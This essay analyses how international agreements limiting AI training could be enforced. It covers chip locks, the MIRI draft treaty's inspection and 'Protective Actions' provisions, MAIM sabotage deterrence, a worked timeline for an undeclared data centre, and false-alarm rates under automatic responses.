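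Locks would be most useful if a government openly expelled the inspectors and started a forbidden run in its declared data centres. They would do nothing about hidden older chips that have no lock. Existing chips may be too easy to tamper with. Scher and Thiergart doubted that these chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and thought most verification technology needed years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor beside an AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

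It may be harder to persuade a great power to accept such a device. A lock would let its main rival disable any bank, hospital or military system that depended on AI, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. If both countries held keys, a government that switched off its rival's chips should expect to lose its own within minutes. Iklé's double sacrifice would then apply to AI, and a violator could use the threat of a mutual shutdown to discourage any response.

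### How the MIRI draft would handle a violation

Under Article XI of the draft, a member that suspects another of cheating sends it a notice. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the dispute can go to an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

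These deadlines are short for arms control. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. But if both sides use all the time available, at least six days will pass before an inspector enters the building, and by then a three-day run will be over.

The Council also decides by consensus, and Articles III and XI make no exception for a member accused of cheating. If accused, China or the United States would have to agree to the inspection of its own data centre and then to its own punishment. The procedure could work well against a third country if Washington and Beijing agreed. In a dispute between the two, each would have the kind of veto that Soviet negotiators wanted in the test-ban commission.

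Article XII gets around the veto by letting any member act alone. A government with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the government does not have to prove intent. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

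Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think a clear threat deters better than an unspoken one. That is sensible and meets Iklé's demand that determination be "evident". But their plan relies on a government keeping its promise not to retaliate after it has already broken the treaty's main promise. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, again by consensus, so a member that bombed its rival on poor evidence could block any ruling against itself.

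Their precedents for these actions include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the June 2025 attacks on Iran. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty, because a rival with superintelligence could dominate or destroy them. MAIM would organise the threats into steps, from secret interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. The clearest trigger they propose is a large group of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is realistic because the largest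 data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues object that a country that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme an enemy sabotages. A state that tries to cheat and fails then ends up roughly where it would have been if it had complied, which is Iklé's cheater's bet again. This objection is strong against attacks that only spoil a training run, but weaker against attacks that destroy the data centre. A country that complied with the MIRI draft would keep its chips and could run existing models on them, so a cheater that lost its data centre would be worse off than if it had complied. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting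 its project, even if nobody attacked it.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers who notice a corrupted model can restore an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. A delay could still help a government enforcing a treaty. If sabotage stretched a three-week training run to six weeks, the government would have three more weeks to resolve questions about the evidence or prepare a stronger response.

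Several critics worry about what would trigger an attack. Abecassis argues that AI systems are taking over AI research gradually, so a rival could keep advancing in small steps without ever taking one that clearly justified an attack. The last stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that a vague threat can still deter. They point out that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although no rival knows exactly what would provoke a military response.

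A government that makes a vague threat still needs to see what its rival is doing. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also think a stable standoff would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's activities and enough ability to sabotage them. MAIM's supporters hope that threats will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would set the trigger earlier, at the point where a rival makes advanced chips or gathers them in large data centres. The MIRI draft's ban on undeclared chips works in much the same way, and an inspector can count chips much more easily than judge how independently an AI system is doing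 research.

Peter Wildeford predicts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM will fail. He and Oscar Delaney argue that it lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage works by stopping the project, so it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But a government whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its engineers and try again. To enforce a treaty, the injured party would probably have to let the violator know it had been caught, and then face the violator's response.

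Sabotage may also get harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, but a state planning to cheat has a strong reason to ignore that advice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. The injured party would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the training run finish.

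### Would worried leaders enforce an agreement?

Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, counts weak enforcement among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He thinks weak enforcement could cause bans on AI research to fail and make it harder to get states to accept inspections. But he considers the problem reversible, because leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement.

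Finke expects much less enforcement, even though he assumes that leaders fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He expects them to comply mainly for the sake of their reputation. The disagreement is partly about what means of enforcement governments would have. Without locks on the chips, even a determined government might have few useful options between a protest and an attack.

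Barnett's argument is strongest when leaders are very frightened. A president who believed that a rival's training run would probably kill everyone would want to stop it whatever the treaty said. A violator would find a threat to do so easier to believe than a promise to keep up a costly trade embargo for years.

A president could sensibly sign a treaty to avoid a risk from AI and still decline to attack a nuclear power that breaks it, because attacking is much more dangerous than signing. As an invented example, suppose the president thinks a rival's forbidden training run has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An air strike would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the run and a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike would cut the risk from AI to 5 percent but add about 5 percent from war, so the president would gain nothing by ordering it. A real president would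 have to make a similar comparison with less information.

Many violations would also be less frightening than this one. A run slightly above 10²⁴ operations might produce a model no better than those already available, and Barnett expects disagreement about how risky it would be to use a given model. The leaders who signed the agreement might have left office by the time of a violation, and their successors could easily care less about it. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and he thinks people may come to depend on AI or want more of it.

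So Barnett is most likely to be right about a flagrant violation soon after the agreement begins. Finke's assumption is safer for planning, because an agreement that could survive weak enforcement would still work if leaders turned out to be more determined. Relying on their determination could cause the agreement to fail the first time they hesitated.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have not agreed on any limits on AI that they would have to enforce. They held talks on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed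 fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. Two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel could help with accidents, but a government hiding a forbidden run would be unlikely to report it.

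Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' headline that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests they remained far apart.

None of these accounts mentions a penalty for breaking a promise. The incident channel could still save time in a future dispute, because one government could ask the other within hours why a data centre's power use had suddenly jumped. The Standing Consultative Commission gave American and Soviet officials a place to ask such questions about missiles, but they took more than three years to settle the question about the new Soviet silos.

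## Designing AI verification from the response backwards

Designers of AI agreements could start with a response that governments would be willing to carry out, then ask what evidence would justify it, who has to see that evidence and by when, and what monitoring could supply it in time. Most proposals instead start with what satellites, inspectors and chips can reveal, and leave governments to work out later how to react.

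The evidence a verification system must provide depends on the planned response. Governments that hope to organise trade sanctions need proof they can publish, but they can wait a few weeks for it. Officials who plan to withhold an operating licence from the violator's chips may need a reading within hours, though few other people have to see it. A government considering an air strike would want the exact location of the chips and near certainty. Designers who choose sensors before they choose a response may therefore buy the wrong sensors.

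Finke reasons this way about how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. He imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would want to be free of the limit before the site opened. Since the fastest construction so far took about four months, he recommends four months' notice. Under the MIRI draft's 12-month rule, a member that gave notice the day construction began would remain bound by the limit for eight months after the site opened.

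### Daley's requirements

In the US-Chinese arrangement that Daley imagines, the two governments would agree in advance which breaches are significant and what consequences follow. Data centres would produce tamper-evident records during training. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. A rapid challenge process would follow, then graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley warns that monitoring provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

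His warning counts against some quite accurate methods. A quarterly audit comparing a data centre's logs with its electricity use might find every forbidden run, but many would have finished before the auditors arrived.

The consequences Daley proposes have a similar weakness. Losing market access would hurt a country over months or years, so it could punish a training run that lasts a few weeks but not interrupt it. He also doesn't say which breach should lead to which consequence, the part governments would find hardest to agree on.

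### A worked case: an undeclared data centre

Suppose a member of an agreement like the MIRI draft buys its AI chips abroad and is secretly building a data centre for 10,000 of them. Construction takes four months. Halfway through, on day 0, a satellite photographs the cooling towers. The chips will start to arrive on day 40, and the site will be ready on day 60.

Other governments could stop the project by suspending chip supplies, since the building is useless without chips. The suspension has to take effect by day 40. If inspectors need five days to search the site and report, the exporting governments need seven days to decide, and customs officials and manufacturers need ten days to stop the shipments, the inspectors have to enter by day 18. The draft allows five days for an explanation and 24 hours for admission. If the Executive Council takes three days to consider the explanation,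 the accuser has to send its first question by day 9.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Latest day for the decision | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | Reasonable suspicion, which may rest on secret intelligence | The government that has the evidence | 9 | Satellites and informants |
| Challenge inspection | Signs of a large data centre and no convincing explanation | Executive Council | 17 | Photographs and power-grid data that the Council can see |
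| Suspension of chip supplies | Inspectors' finding of an undeclared site, or a refusal to admit them | Governments that control chip exports | 30 | Inspection report and shipping records |
| Wider sanctions | Proof that the public will accept as impartial, and signs that building continues | Each government for itself | 60 | Published inspection report and new photographs |

On day 18 of the timetable, the inspectors would find a building with plenty of power and cooling but no chips. If the agreement restricted only chips, they would have no breach to report. The agreement would therefore also have to require members to declare large data centres before building them.

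The timetable also shows how good the monitoring has to be. If analysts can recognise the cooling equipment 45 days into construction, a satellite has to photograph the area about every two weeks. Daily photographs would gain two weeks at most. A chip register that members update every 90 days would be too slow. The exporting governments would need to know where the chips were while still in transit. Scher and Thiergart describe such records, in which firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain.

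Some preparation has to happen before day 0. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. Unless they agree on a list beforehand, an argument about names could use up the time. Officials from another member may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before entry, so they would have to be close by. The Chemical Weapons Convention is faster on paper. Its inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice, and the host cannot refuse them, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

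Exporters could also withhold large chip orders by default. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international agency has found compliant. The agency could then stop supplies by withdrawing its approval, without the exporters having to negotiate a new penalty in seven days. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to make shared export controls last if a member later decided to break them.

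Suspending supplies would fail if the builder had already taken its chips from a declared site, and it might claim to have lost them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a response to this "missing chips problem". If every chip needed its own operating licence, the other members could refuse licences for the missing ones. An honest government would lose nothing, because it could not use lost chips anyway, so members could refuse licences on fairly weak evidence.

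### Automatic consequences and false alarms

A violator has less reason to hope for delay if the consequence follows without a new decision. In *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2007) wanted the UN Security Council to decide on its first response to nuclear violations before any case arose. A state that the IAEA reported for non-compliance would have to suspend uranium enrichment and similar work for a set period, but could keep generating nuclear power. The Council would also give inspectors wider rights if the IAEA asked.

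Goldschmidt, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, thinks this would probably have brought Iran before the Council in November 2003. Many governments feared that a referral would lead to sanctions, and France, Germany and Britain agreed to delay the referral in return for a temporary, voluntary halt to enrichment. A mild first step, known in advance, might have removed that fear. Goldschmidt (2010) later proposed strong automatic sanctions if Iran took any of three specified steps, such as producing highly enriched uranium.

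But an automatic consequence can make officials reluctant to declare a violation. Early in 1993 the IAEA's board criticised North Korea for failing to cooperate but avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report the country to the Security Council.

Governments can also refuse to enforce an automatic penalty, as they did after the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. Galbraith (2021) explains that any one of the seven states that negotiated the 2015 deal, including Iran, could end the sanctions relief on 30 days' notice. According to the United Nations, the old sanctions applied again from 27 September 2025, but Russia and China deny this. A year later, The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair and no expert panel. The snapback procedure kept a veto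 from blocking the return of sanctions, but members could still veto an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia and China did so on 17 September 2026, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the extension, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported.

False alarms are the main danger of automatic responses to AI violations. Suppose a country has 500 monitored data centres, each sends one reading a day, and one reading in 10,000 wrongly indicates a forbidden run. The system would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If each automatically led to an inspection, the country would come close to the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year for any one member, all of them unnecessary. If each led to sanctions, the country would soon leave the agreement. And if each permanently shut down a data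 centre, the country's government might mistake the shutdown for an attack and retaliate before anyone had checked the sensor.

It makes sense to start by automating the decision to inspect. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection without an accusation from any government. They observe that governments have not requested challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator.

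An inspection may still come too late for a three-day run. A compromise would be an automatic 48-hour pause at the suspect data centre, after which its chips would restart unless officials decided otherwise. With 18 false alarms a year, the 500 data centres would together lose about 0.02 percent of their working time. The pause would require reliable locks on the chips, and it would not affect a hidden site whose chips had no locks.

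Aarne and Petrie consider going further and having chips enforce the rules themselves, for example by refusing to train a model above a set size. They think an agreement based on verification and retaliation would probably be more stable. If one country secretly learned to bypass the rules in its chips, its rivals might need a long time to unlock their own chips. Under a verification agreement, they could abandon the limits as soon as they detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breach that could be decisive even if it were short, but they do not find that plausible at present.

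### Who declares the violation

Somebody still has to judge whether a breach is real. Franck (2002), in *Inspections and Their Enforcement*, pointed out that the Security Council had threatened Serbia and Iraq with consequences without settling who would decide that they had broken its terms. Letting any state decide alone would lead to "enforcement by anyone", while giving every permanent member a veto would lead to "enforcement by no one". He proposed that the permanent members keep their veto when the Council designs the rules, but that the Council apply those rules by a vote of nine of its 15 members, with no veto.

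The MIRI draft has both of Franck's problems, since the United States and China can each block its two-member Council and any member may attack a suspected superintelligence project on its own judgment. A majority vote would require more members on the Council, but the two countries would probably not let others outvote them on access to their military data centres.

Governments might accept a body that only established the facts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. An international institution supplied the inspectors in about 47 percent of cases in treaties with many members, against 5 percent in treaties between two countries. The researchers think governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral institution's findings as political. But such a body might struggle to recruit, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while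 senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The IAEA already works roughly like this, in that it reports what it finds and governments decide what to do. An AI inspectorate could be required to publish its findings by a fixed day, even if its members disagreed about what to call them. In the worked case, the exporting governments would have the report on day 23 whether or not the Council had reached a consensus. Each could then decide for itself, although a government that depended on trade with the violator might still find reasons to wait.

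### What evidence to show, and to whom

Secret intelligence is often the earliest evidence. An engineer on the project may know about it months before a satellite could photograph the building. But the exporting governments may refuse to act on evidence they cannot see, and publishing it could expose the engineer.

The MIRI draft makes this worse. Members would send intelligence to a central technical body, which would have to share all of it with both the United States and China. If an American agency reported a secret Chinese site, Beijing would learn how much the agency knew and perhaps how it had found out. The draft also promises to protect informants' identities, but the body might be unable to do both when only a few people could have known the facts.

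A government can get around this by using secret intelligence to decide where to look and an inspection to get evidence it can share. In the worked case, the informant's report would justify only the first question, which the accuser can ask without anyone's approval. This takes time, though, and it fails if the accused can block the inspection.

Beginning with the response can also reduce how much an inspected country has to reveal, because designers who know exactly which facts the response requires can leave the rest out of the records. The exporters in the worked case need proof that a large undeclared site exists, which inspectors can provide without learning what the site's chips will compute. Daley worries that even summary records of chip use could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and he wants the inspected country to be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected,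 kept and passed on.

### Small penalties or large ones

A small penalty that a violator expects can deter better than a large one it doubts will be imposed, but the small penalty can also be too small to matter. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. This was easy to do, but Russia had already stopped inspections and did not resume them. A government that expected a large military advantage from a secret AI model would hardly give up the model to avoid a few extra inspections.

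Graduated consequences are meant to solve this, but working through them one at a time takes too long. If governments spent a week on each of four steps, a violator with 10,000 chips would have nearly finished a run of 10²⁵ operations by the end of the fourth. It would be better to match the first response to the size of the breach. A data centre that sent its records late might get an extra inspection, while a government that hid 10,000 chips would immediately lose its supply of new ones.

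### Measuring readiness to respond

A detection rate is a poor measure of an AI agreement because it doesn't show whether detection came in time or whether anyone could act on it. Suppose officials run 20 surprise exercises based on the worked case. The monitoring system finds 18 of the 20 imaginary sites, a detection rate of 90 percent, but it finds only 12 of them early enough. Governments reach a decision by the deadline in six of those 12 exercises, and in four of the six, officials have the legal power and staff to carry it out. Only 20 percent of the exercises therefore end in an effective response. Finding the last two sites would at best raise that to 30 percent.

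The exercises would show where the process failed, but they would probably make governments look more decisive than they are, because nobody in an exercise risks a real war or loses a real export contract, and presidents rarely take part.

Lawyers could check more reliably whether officials have standing legal authority to respond. For each planned response, they would name the law that permits it and the official who can order it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 11 of the jurisdictions it examined had a body to evaluate AI models. Only the European Union's AI Office could act on its findings. The others, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Governments might well rely on them for evidence under a future treaty, and another authority would then have to be ready to use it.

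Decision times are easy to record, but the count should start with the first good evidence. Three European governments waited about six years before making the formal complaint that triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, so counting only the 30 days after the complaint makes the response look fast. Staffing also matters. Before the sanctions returned, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the expert panel, which they had not managed to do a year later.

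Governments would have to decide how much of their response plans and exercise results to publish. Iklé thought a violator had to be able to see the injured party's determination, and a list of officials with the power to stop chip exports would be good evidence of it. But publishing the results of a failed exercise would show a violator where to expect delay.

### When to spend the money on detection

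Planning backwards from the response can lead to more spending on detection. An effective response requires both detection and readiness to act, so if governments are ready to act but would miss most violations, they should buy better sensors. Governments may be in this position with small data centres. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips, based on the evidence that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and even the best-prepared export authority could not act against a site it did not know about.

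Earlier detection can also be the easiest way to gain time. In the worked case, if analysts recognised the building two weeks sooner, there would be more time for every later stage. It might be much harder to persuade several exporting governments to decide in three days instead of seven. More accurate sensors also help because governments are more willing to act when an alarm is probably real.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that inspectors could not verify limits on AI because the same model can do harmless and dangerous work, and that China would sign an agreement only to break it. They want the United States to deny China chips without any agreement. Their first objection is strong against limits on how countries use AI, but the inspectors in the worked case would only have to find a large undeclared building.

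Chip controls also seem to need better monitoring. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have tried to rent restricted chips through cloud services. Buyers would evade a suspension of chip supplies in the same ways unless somebody monitored resellers and cloud companies.

Dodge and Hochberg also recall that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. More inspectors would not have helped. After a failed exercise, officials could ask whether governments would have acted if they had known about the violation sooner or with more certainty. If so, the money should go to detection.
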